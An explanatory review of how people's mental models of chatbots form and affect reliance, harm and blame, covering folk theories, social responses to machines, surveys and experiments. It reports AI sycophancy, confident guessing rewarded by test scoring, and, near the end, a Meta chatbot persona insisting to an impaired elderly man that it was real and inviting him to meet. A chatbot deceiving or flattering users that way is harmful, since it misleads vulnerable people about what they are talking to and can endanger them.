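# How people's beliefs about chatbots affect who is harmed and who is blamed

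## What a mental model of a chatbot is

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The chatbots most people now use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which engineers train on very large collections of text to produce more text. Few users know in detail how this works, but they all need some idea of what sort of thing is replying to decide what to make of the reply.

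A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which the person uses to predict it and to decide what to do with it. A related term is "folk theory", which Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, used for an explanation that people pick up from everyday experience or from each other, and that a social group shares. It counts as a theory because it applies to many similar situations, lets people make predictions and guides what they do. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" for a kind of explanation, whoever gives it, so the word doesn't imply ignorance. Lin notes that a researcher can hold both a technical account and a folk theory of the same system.

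### The thermostat study

Kempton studied thermostats because people adjust them often without being taught at school how they work. Interviews with Michigan residents revealed two theories. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so turning the dial far up only makes it run longer. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and they reject the valve theory.

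Kempton estimated, on thin evidence, that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Of 12 people he interviewed closely, two gave the full theory and at least three gave part of it. The rest of his evidence came from a survey of 38 houses in Wales and some unpublished data on 43 students.

The valve theory seemed to guide how people used their thermostats. One informant, Bill, compared the dial to a gas pedal and described turning it up high to get hot air out fast, then turning it down again. Automatic recordings from houses in New Jersey showed one household that changed the setting mainly around waking, meals and bedtime, and another that changed it at least hourly whenever someone was awake. Kempton thought the second household was following the valve theory. But nobody had interviewed that household, and Kempton admitted that a family quarrel over the temperature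 could produce the same record.

The valve theory is wrong, but it often led people to do the right thing. It implies that a lower setting at night saves fuel, which is true, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman's husband reasoned from the feedback theory and concluded that turning the heat down saved nothing, because the furnace would have to warm everything up again. His theory of the thermostat was better, but he had no theory of heat loss. The valve theory's drawbacks were mostly needless adjustments, along with wasted fuel when someone forgot to turn the dial back down. Kempton was unsure that converting people to the feedback theory would help, since many might stop lowering the heat at night.

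Some details of the study also apply to chatbots. The feedback theory was both more accurate and more human-like. Kempton summed it up as a little person inside the thermostat who feels the cold and flips a switch. So anthropomorphism, attributing human qualities to something that is not human, can lead to good predictions, at least for a device that does one thing. People's theories were also hard to change. Bill worked out a partial feedback theory during the interview, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it.

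People's beliefs about heating did not determine how they used the controls. Bill thought it "sinful" to crank up the heat, so he sometimes set the dial to the temperature he wanted and waited in the cold, as a believer in feedback would. Other people may not act on their theories at all. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, which followed radiator settings in 47 flats for twelve months, classed about a quarter of households as barely touching the controls.

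### How a chatbot produces text

A folk theory about a thermostat is easy to check against how the thermostat works. A chatbot has more parts, but the outline of how it works is fairly simple, and Lin describes it.

The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After this process is repeated over an enormous amount of text, the weights contain a great deal of information about language and the world, in compressed form and with some detail lost.

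When a user sends a message, the model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the software picks either the most likely token or one drawn with some randomness. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers.

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Companies therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that second stage, people judge the model's answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of answers they preferred more likely. The company also builds a product around the model, with standing instructions that the user does not see, safety filters, and often tools such as web search.

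The product also supplies most of what looks like memory. Lin distinguishes three places where information can be held. The weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The context is the text in front of the model, including the conversation so far. Logs and user profiles sit outside the model, and the product can insert pieces of them into the context. So when a chatbot asks about a user's sick dog a month later, the product probably stored a note and inserted it into the context, though the user may well feel remembered by someone.

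Calling a chatbot "just autocomplete" describes its training objective accurately but is misleading about what the product can do. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Each step was still next-token prediction, but a user who expected only autocomplete would have badly underrated the system, and one who expected a mind would have overrated it.

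### Why the answers sound confident, and why they agree

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Pretraining is part of the explanation. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The other part is how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores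 zero. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests end up with a model that guesses.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models also learn to sound confident and fluent because the people who rate their answers during training often prefer such answers to hedged ones. This is probably where ordinary intuition fails worst. When a person names an exact date without hesitating, listeners reasonably take it as a sign that the person knows. But training can lead a chatbot to give an exact date just as easily whether or not it has the information.

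Chatbots differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures the share where it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. A model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right and gives wrong answers to 15 of the other 30 has a rate of 50%. The lowest current rate is 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4. In September 2026, on the version of the test then in use, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92%. A user who learned from one chatbot how far to trust chatbots in general could be quite wrong about another.

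Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), summarising earlier research, traces it to training on human feedback, which rewards the responses raters like, and raters prefer responses that agree with them. Sycophancy can therefore arise without anyone at the company intending it. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that the same training reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories. Still, users who state an opinion before asking about it may influence the answer. If they believe the chatbot is an independent judge, they will treat its agreement as a second opinion, even though it may partly reflect their own.

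### Social responses to machines

People responded socially to computers long before computers could write well. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that was very simple by modern standards. It scanned a typed sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them and rearranged the pieces using rules. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could swap the pronouns, add a stock phrase and return "What makes you think I hate you".

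The best-known version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking, not that the therapist knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum saw that the speaker was supplying the intelligence, and that this maintained the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood".

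*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) contains the famous anecdote about a secretary who asked to try the program, typed a few sentences and then asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. The secretary had watched the program being written and knew perfectly well that it was a machine. Weizenbaum thought this showed how well the illusion held up. The anecdote is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because someone writing a diary may also want the boss out of the room without supposing that the diary understands. Weizenbaum also told new users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and reported that the replies quickly deteriorated when users stepped out of the role.

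In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others tested the idea in experiments. They argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically, or "mindlessly", as Nass and Moon (2000) put it in *Machines and Mindlessness*. This position, known as "Computers Are Social Actors", differs from anthropomorphism, in which a person believes, at some level, that the machine has human qualities. Nass and his colleagues thought that people could be polite to a machine without any such belief.

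Their best-known experiment tested politeness. A computer tutored students, tested them, and then praised its own tutoring. Some students rated the computer on the same machine, and others rated it on an identical machine in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5, as people do when the person they are rating is the one asking. The program had no face or voice, and it never referred to itself as "I".

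That comparison used ten people per group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found no difference, 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to technology while it is new to them, and that desktop computers are no longer new. This may be right, but the replication can't show whether the effect faded or was never as large as it appeared in the original groups of ten. Heyselaar also says that participants today may have been polite on both machines because they assume all computers are connected.

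Neither experiment shows much about programs that write fluent, personal replies. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but has not shown, that the social effect will hold for chatbots, because they are still new and give off stronger social cues. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), reviewing the wider literature in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also think that people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer. They use "ELIZA effect" to mean reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. Modern chatbots often don't reveal their limits within a few exchanges, as ELIZA did.

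### Tool, friend and oracle

Freire and colleagues write that people come to treat chatbots as "a friend or a trusted expert". If we add the plainer view that a chatbot is a tool, we can roughly divide beliefs into tool, friend and oracle, where an oracle is the trusted expert. This division is a way to sort the evidence, not a finding about how minds are organised.

Someone who sees a chatbot as a tool expects it to do a job and expects to be in charge of it. A company did build the product for a purpose, but this belief can hide how much training shapes the chatbot's answers. Someone who sees it as a friend treats it as a social partner. The chatbot does respond to what the user tells it and may store details from earlier conversations, but its answers are warm at least partly because raters rewarded warmth. Someone who sees it as an oracle treats it as an authority that knows the answer.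 Chatbots do answer many questions correctly, which makes this belief easy to acquire and the wrong answers hard to spot.

One person can hold several of these models. Kempton suspected that most people combined the valve and feedback theories of thermostats, and chatbots allow far more mixing. A user might treat a chatbot as a tool when fixing a spreadsheet at work and as a friend late at night, and might trust its medical advice more because its replies have been kind.

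People's beliefs about what a chatbot is do not correspond neatly to how much mind they see in it. Researchers who study mind perception separate agency (capacities such as planning and self-control) from experience (such as pain and pleasure). Someone who sees a chatbot as an oracle has to think it competent but does not have to think it has feelings, whereas most people would probably expect a friend to have some of both.

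### From belief to blame

The argument that people's beliefs about chatbots matter has four steps. A person believes something about what a chatbot is. Because of that belief, the person relies on the chatbot, meaning they act on its output or defer to it. This reliance leads to harm. Other people then decide whether the user, the chatbot, or the deployer (the company that offers the system to the public) is to blame.

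Each link between belief, reliance and harm can fail. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* warns that people who overestimate a chatbot's understanding may rely on it too heavily for legal advice or mental health, and that sceptics may ignore help they could use. That is plausible, but the example of Bill and his thermostat shows that people do not always act on what they believe. Reliance can also come before the belief, if someone starts using a chatbot out of convenience or loneliness and only later comes to regard it as a friend. Reliance is often harmless or helpful, and is a problem in itself only when the system's output does not warrant it, which is called overreliance. A person who comes to harm after long use of a chatbot may also have been in trouble before they started using it. Showing that the belief caused the harm would require knowing what would have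 happened to the same person with a different belief.

The last step involves a second set of beliefs, those of the juror, judge or journalist who looks at the case later. Their mental model of the chatbot may differ from that of the person harmed. A user might have taken the chatbot for an authority, while a juror who thinks of it as a tool wonders why anyone would believe it. Another juror might see the chatbot as close to a person and blame it for the harm. Lin recounts that in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

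Researchers also need different evidence to study the two sets of beliefs. They can give mock jurors, volunteers who decide an invented case, different descriptions of the same chatbot and see whether the verdicts change, but they cannot ethically give people a false belief about a chatbot and wait for a serious injury. So for the most serious harms, researchers have to reconstruct what the user believed afterwards, from chat logs and from the accounts of families and companies who may by then be on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

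## What people believe about chatbots and what changes their minds

Researchers were collecting folk theories of software before most people had used a chatbot. They mainly studied theories about the social media feed, the stream of posts that appears when someone opens Facebook or a similar service. An algorithm selects and orders the posts, but users see only the result and have to guess how the algorithm works, much as Kempton's householders guessed how a thermostat worked.

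### Folk theories of social media feeds

At first, many users did not know that software curated their feeds. The computer scientist Karrie Karahalios said in a talk that only 38% of people knew this in 2012, according to loosely paraphrased notes in Joho the Blog (2017). People who did know had explanations for what they saw, such as the "personal engagement theory", which holds that what people see depends on what they like and click on.

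In *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found ten folk theories, some of which the researchers had not expected. They also showed users alternative versions of their feeds, including one with "seams", or visible hints about what the algorithm was doing. Users who saw the hints quickly formed theories and made plans based on them. Users have practical reasons to form such theories. If clicking on a cousin's photos brings up more of the cousin's posts, a user can click on them to keep in touch. Someone who wants friends but not colleagues to see a post has to predict who the feed will show it to, and a wrong prediction can lead to embarrassment or harassment.

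Forty interviews can show that a theory exists but not how common it is. To reach more people, French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds in a study of 3,375 people. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds answers that tend to go together, on a second sample of 1,547 people to work out the theories behind the metaphors. They repeated the analysis on 1,597 more people. Hancock later helped apply the same idea to AI.

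Chatbots give people much more to reason from than feeds do. A chatbot writes in sentences, displays messages such as "searching for restaurants", and will explain how it works if asked, although that explanation is also generated text and may be wrong. Few people seem to ask. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 students use a chatbot for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), and none of them asked it how it produced its answers.

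### How users explain a chatbot's answers

The Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (reported in Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). The most common use was searching for information.

Most people know what chatbots do but not how they do it. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses a Searchlight Institute poll of 2,301 American adults from August 2025, in which 86% correctly said that chatbots write text and answer questions with it. Asked how a chatbot produces an answer, 45% said it looks up an exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script, and only 28% said it guesses the next word. Some of these answers were probably guesses, since 42% of respondents had never used a chatbot. But someone who does believe that a chatbot looks up its answers has little reason to expect it to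 make up a fluent one, because a database either has a record or lacks it.

The theory is closer to the truth for some products than for others. Seymour's students used Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out. They most often described it as a search engine that searched for their question and summarised the results. Seymour and colleagues point out that this is surprisingly close to what Copilot does, since it bases its answers on Bing search results. The students agreed that Copilot chose its information by popularity, but they disagreed about what popularity meant. Some thought it used the top search results, some the pages with the most clicks, and some whatever claim appeared most often.

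They also carried over habits from search engines. For example, when they could not explain a result, some wondered whether a company had paid to be included.

Participants' theories about the chatbot affected how they wrote their questions. Those who thought a detailed question gets a detailed answer wrote as much as they could. Others believed the chatbot misses details in long messages, so they split a task into several short ones. Some wrote as they would to a person because the chatbot replied like one. Participants also commonly believed that repeating a question word for word later would get the same answer, provided the sources had not changed. A chatbot's answers can vary even then, though the assumption would be fair for a database.

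The students often blamed themselves when Copilot gave them a poor answer, thinking a better prompt would have worked. People interviewed in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*, by the news research centre CNTI, also forgave chatbots' mistakes. They gently corrected the chatbot, but did not show the news media the same patience. A better prompt does sometimes help, but a user who blames the prompt for every failure will have trouble noticing when the product is at fault, and may accept blame that belongs to the company.

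### Holding two theories at once

People who can describe how a chatbot works do not always use that knowledge to explain its answers. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, studied 16 people who regularly used chatbots to look things up. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, and nearly all of those who gave their education had a master's degree. Many could say that a chatbot is a statistical model trained on a large body of text. When they tried to explain a particular answer, though, they often reverted to describing a database that the chatbot searched or filtered. One participant said that the system calculates which word is likely to come next, but later said that it finds resources "in this database" and assembles a response.

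Teaching people how a language model works may help less than hoped if they can recite the explanation but don't use it. Eleven of the 16 people in this well-educated group were unclear about how the training data, the model and their own question combined to produce a reply. The general public probably has more trouble.

Some of their less technical explanations worked fairly well. Six participants compared chatbots to people, such as a junior assistant whose work needs checking. They described the chatbot as wanting to please its user and therefore overselling its abilities. A language model may not want to please anyone, but the description predicts sycophancy quite accurately. As in Kempton's study of thermostats, a human-like explanation can be useful. Other theories were superstitions, or at least hard to test. One participant thought the quality of answers changed at night because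 of website traffic.

Li, Kim and Lou (*Into the black box*, 2026) used focus groups to study where such theories come from. They found that people interpret terms like "machine learning", draw conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and compare chatbots to familiar objects. All of these can mislead. For example, someone might reasonably but wrongly conclude from the word "learning" that each correction retrains the model. Seymour's students had learned mostly by trial and error, with some help from friends and social media, and none mentioned using the company's guidance.

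Interviews and focus groups show people's reasoning and contradictions, which multiple-choice polls hide. But people make up theories on the spot when a researcher asks for one. CNTI also found that interviewees lacked words for how chatbots process information and fell back on "thinking" and "reading", so a person who says that a chatbot "thinks" may believe that it has a mind or may just have no better verb.

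### Knowing about errors and checking for them

Most users know that chatbots make mistakes. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of people said they had come across inaccurate answers from chatbots in the previous 30 days, although only 19% said it happened quite often or very often. These figures include only the errors that people noticed.

Users check chatbots' answers in different ways. Participants in the study by Degachi and colleagues searched the web, asked again, compared several chatbots, or questioned the chatbot about its answer. Seymour's students said they would check anything with real consequences, usually on Google. But they also believed that Copilot got its answers from a search engine, so by their own account they would be checking it against much the same sources.

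The students were less careful about links. When Copilot cited a web page for a factual claim, many took the citation as proof and did not open it. One student had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and looked at a source when the interviewer prompted them to. It belonged to a training course on talking to people in distress, with "thyme" in its name. The student was confused but still thought the answer sounded logical. The students were used to academic work, where a citation normally supports the sentence it follows, and Seymour and colleagues suggest that this is why they trusted Copilot's citations. It may also have made them more trusting than other users.

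### The company behind the chatbot

Users also have theories about who else handles their information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the United States to go through the steps of booking a hotel with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, then draw where their information went. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used a plugin, or add-on, from the travel company Expedia.

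The drawings of Gemini fell into four types:

| Role of the chatbot | What participants believed | Participants (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Key player | Gemini actively handles the booking and passes information to Google, but trust in Google does not carry over to it | 4 |
| Medium | Gemini is a window through which the user deals with Google, and trust in Google carries over | 4 |
| Representation | Gemini and Google are the same thing, so trust in one is trust in the other | 4 |
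| Agent | Gemini deals directly with the hotel service, and Google does not appear as a separate company | 9 |

People who saw Gemini and Google as one differed in whether they trusted the chatbot. One participant was happy to give it payment details because Google was familiar, while another refused because of Google's record on privacy.

With ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew the agent model. They showed information going from themselves to ChatGPT and on to Expedia, and left out OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They tended to trust this arrangement more than Google's and had fewer concerns about it. Wang and colleagues find this surprising, because people usually trust a company's own services more than those of outsiders.

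Expedia's good reputation may explain part of the difference. Participants also used a shared account and invented personal details, so they were not risking their own information. Those who left OpenAI out of their sketches of a hotel booking may still have heard of it. Even so, the result matters for blame, because a user who pictures only themselves, a chatbot and a travel firm may not think of the developer as someone who could have prevented a mistake.

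### Metaphors for AI

The largest collection of metaphors for AI is in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025). Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and to say why. They used software to group similar answers, then merged the groups by hand into 20.

Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up 10% of the metaphors, brains another 10%, search engines 9% and assistants 8%. Genies and fortune tellers accounted for 4%, and teachers for 3%. Only 2% compared AI to a friend and 1% to a god.

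The 2% figure is a poor measure of how many people hold friend beliefs, because the question was about AI in general and each person gave one metaphor, which often mixed several ideas. One participant described "a genius friend who you can ask pretty much anything" but who lacked emotional capacity. Cheng and colleagues counted this as a friend, though the description fits an oracle at least as well. Another participant said that AI is like a professor because "it always has the answer", so an oracle belief was counted under "teacher".

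The researchers also scored how human-like each metaphor was by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI" better than "it" would. "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because a human pronoun fits easily. By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period. Warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons with friends, teachers, assistants and gods became more common, and those with computers and search engines became rarer. A different group of people answered each month, so the figures show changes in the public's language rather than in individuals' views. The data end in August 2024, before much of the later growth in chatbot use.

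People who chose warm or competent metaphors for AI trusted it more. Human-like metaphors were also linked to more trust, but less strongly. Demographic details and frequency of use accounted for 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI. Adding all the metaphor measures raised this to 21%, leaving most of the variation unexplained. The data also don't show that metaphors cause trust, since someone who already likes AI will probably describe it warmly.

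Researchers can compare groups more precisely by asking people to rate how far a chatbot has particular mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. Ratings pick up small shifts that an interviewer would miss, but they don't show what people mean by their answers. Two people may both agree that a chatbot remembers things when one is thinking of saved notes and the other of something more like human memory.

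Usage logs record what people do, including asking personal questions they might not mention to an interviewer, but not why they do it. Some of Degachi's participants opened a new chat when the chatbot seemed stuck, because they thought the earlier conversation was influencing it. Another user might open one only to change the subject, and the log would look the same.

### An experiment with machines, tools and companions

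None of these methods can show what causes a belief. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether presenting a language model differently changes what people think it is.

In the first experiment, in November 2024, researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video described tasks people can do with language models and gave tips for using them. The companion video presented the models as potential social partners with intentions of their own.

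The researchers took this division from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his scheme, people can explain a complicated thing by its physical workings, by what it is designed to do, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims. For example, they can explain a thermostat's behaviour by its switch, by its job of keeping a house warm, or by its "wanting" the room at twenty degrees.

Apart from the central part, the videos shared a narrator, much of their script and a similar style. But the machine and tool videos showed the model as a labelled box, while the companion video showed it as a robot figure, so the picture may have contributed to the effect along with the words.

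Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how fully language models possess 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave an average of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. The video had mentioned five of the capacities, but the difference remained when the researchers left those five out, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. Viewers of the companion video also rated language models as more human-like, at 2.62 against 2.15.

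The averages combine ratings that differed greatly by kind of capacity. Whatever they had watched, participants gave fairly high ratings to cognitive capacities, such as knowing things, and very low ratings to emotional capacities and to physical ones, such as feeling tired. The five-minute companion video raised the cognitive average from 4.47 to 5.00 and the emotional average from 1.62 to 2.15, but had no effect on the physical average. It made people a little more willing to attribute something like feelings to a language model, but 2.15 is still near the bottom of the scale, so the typical viewer was not persuaded that the model has them.

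The machine and tool videos did not noticeably lower these ratings compared with no video. Perhaps most people already saw language models roughly as machines or tools, or perhaps it is easier to persuade people that something has a mind than that it lacks one. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings (4.95, against 4.47 with no video).

Seeing more of a mind in the model did not go with greater trust. People who watched the tool video rated their trust in a model's outputs at 4.77, compared with 4.31 for those who watched the companion video. The no-video and machine groups fell in between, so it is unclear whether the tool video increased trust, the companion video reduced it, or both. The result does not fit well with the idea that making a chatbot seem more human makes people believe what it writes. It also suggests that people who see a chatbot as a tool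 are not necessarily cautious about it. The tool viewers had just heard what language models are good for, and they felt more confident about using them than people who had seen no video (5.39 against 4.70).

### When a changed belief leaves behaviour alone

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities. The behavioural test had eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. The researchers chose questions that few people could answer from memory. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance.

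Half of Theta's answers were correct. Separately, half contradicted themselves. For example, an answer might give the time food spends in the oesophagus as about 7 seconds and later as around 30. Chen and colleagues measured reliance by how often a participant's final answer matched Theta's.

Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the video made no significant difference. Agreement was 76% with no video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. People who had just started to see language models as having more of a mind accepted the models' answers about as often as everyone else.

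The machine video did have a narrower effect, on how people responded to inconsistent answers. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of inconsistent ones. Among those who had seen the machine video, agreement fell further, from 87% to 57%. The video had explained that a model picks each word from several likely ones, which may have prepared viewers for inconsistent answers.

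This caution could not improve anyone's score by itself, because the researchers had made inconsistent answers correct as often as consistent ones. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign that an answer is wrong. Wrong answers that are consistent are a harder problem, and the machine video did not visibly protect participants from them. When Theta was wrong, participants overall got only 25% of the questions right, compared with the 50% they would have got by guessing.

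Agreement with Theta is an imperfect measure of reliance on it, because people may already believe the answer it gives. Participants agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% of the time when it was right, though the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the wrong answers matched what people already believed.

Beliefs and reliance were weakly connected. Each extra point in people's ratings of language models' cognitive capacities went with roughly 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta, while ratings of emotional capacities did not predict agreement. If the cognitive link is causal, the half-point rise that the companion video produced in the first experiment would lift agreement from 76% to about 77%, a change far too small to detect with groups of 150 people. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on this task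 but not a small one, which could still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

It also matters which belief changes. Someone asking a factual question needs to know whether the chatbot is competent, not whether it has feelings. The reverse might be true for someone deciding whether to confide in it or whether it would be unkind to stop writing to it. Chen and colleagues did not test such decisions. They acknowledge that their participants saw one short message and then answered trivia questions with nothing at stake, while people outside the laboratory hear conflicting messages for years and may ask about their health.

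The makeup of the sample is another limitation. The researchers excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week from the second experiment, so the results provide little evidence about heavy users, who have the most opportunity to be harmed. More than 90% of the participants had at least a four-year degree.

Using a chatbot can also counteract a message about it. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who answered the questions with Theta's help before rating it put its cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated it first. The difference was similar in the tool group. Theta contradicted itself half the time, which is much worse than a good current chatbot, so this may show only that people think less of a system after watching it fail. Someone whose chatbot is nearly always right might come to think more of it.

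People's behaviour can also change without much change in their beliefs. Seymour and colleagues describe an experiment in which Brachman and colleagues gave users of a natural-language system an explanation of either how the system handled requests or how other people had successfully worded theirs. Users who got the second explanation edited their requests more and did better at their tasks, but neither explanation much improved users' mental models of the system. Correcting users' beliefs is therefore only one way to prevent harm, and may not be the quickest.

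### Motives and human-like design

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues tried to change people's beliefs about a chatbot's motives in a 2023 experiment that Chen and colleagues cite. They gave everyone the same chatbot but told some people that it had caring motives, some that it had manipulative ones and some that it had none. People who believed that it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. A sentence or two of introduction could therefore affect how people saw a whole conversation. But these are ratings of the chatbot, and the Theta experiment shows why we should not assume that people's decisions follow their ratings.

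Designers can suggest that a chatbot has a mind without saying so. Chen and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, write that people often credit a polite or human-looking system with more human-like abilities and treat it more like a person. Wang and colleagues cite work by Ischen and colleagues in which people who saw a chatbot as more human-like worried less about privacy and felt more comfortable disclosing information. Much of this research used imaginary systems or ones the researchers had built for the purpose, and people may react differently to a product they already know.

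Too much friendliness can instead put people off. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway who used My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks. Several said they were instinctively polite to it, though they knew it was a chatbot. But some found its warmth uncomfortable or fake, and one called it "a system to stroke one's ego".

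Participants who approached My AI as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who saw it as a social chatbot were more tolerant of imprecise answers. Participants formed these views themselves, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern. If the views do explain it, seeing a chatbot as a friend would make people more forgiving of its errors without making them think it is more accurate.

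Some designers try to correct users' beliefs by showing more of how a system works. Degachi and colleagues gave 16 participants four versions of a search chatbot. The first showed only answers, the second added sources, the third added the system's search query, and the fourth added a note on whether the sources supported the answer. Participants liked the sources and often opened them, unlike many of Seymour's students. But most did not infer from the sources that the chatbot had searched the web, partly because some had seen chatbots invent links or add them afterwards. The extra information helped mainly those who already had a fairly complete mental model, and participants became less satisfied as the researchers added more. However, everyone used the versions in the same order, so tiredness or an earlier bad answer could also have lowered satisfaction.

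A more direct approach is to mark the doubtful parts of an answer. Degachi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Spatharioti and colleagues reduced overreliance on a chatbot's search results by highlighting passages of high and low confidence. Users need to notice the highlighting, but they don't need any particular theory of language models. Some laws instead target the belief itself by requiring reminders that the user is not talking to a person. News reports may also shape beliefs through their choice of words, but it is hard to infer the effect of years of headlines from the effect of a five-minute video.

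Ordinary use also changes people's beliefs, in different directions. Over the four weeks, some of the My AI users came to find it more natural to talk to and discovered new uses for it, while others grew more critical as they noticed errors and advertising. None of them described forming a strong bond with it. However, Landerberg and colleagues had recruited people with little experience of My AI and asked them to try it, and people who seek out a chatbot for company may respond quite differently.

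## When a user treats a chatbot as a friend

Some people seek out a chatbot for company. Companies design or market companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. One of these, Replika, had about 30 million users by 2024, according to *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025). On Character.AI, another popular service, people talk to characters that they or other users have created. But people probably turn to ordinary assistants for company more often. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most had used a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a dedicated companion.

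Critics of these products fear that a user will confide in the chatbot, come to feel that it understands and cares, and grow attached to it. They fear the user will then see less of other people, and suffer when the chatbot fails, changes or encourages something dangerous. Researchers have tested some of these steps much better than others.

### What "friend" can mean

A person who calls a chatbot a friend might believe it is human, might know it is software but believe it has feelings, or might be pretending. Each case calls for a different response. A label reading "AI" should correct the first person's belief, but the other two already know that the chatbot is software.

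*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes a man who literally believed a chatbot was a person. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke years earlier, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. He was chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Facebook's owner, Meta. The chatbot became romantic and proposed a meeting. Wongbandue asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, and one reply read "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" Another gave a New York address and a door code.

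One evening in March 2025 he packed a bag and hurried out to catch a train, although his family had tried all day to stop him. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

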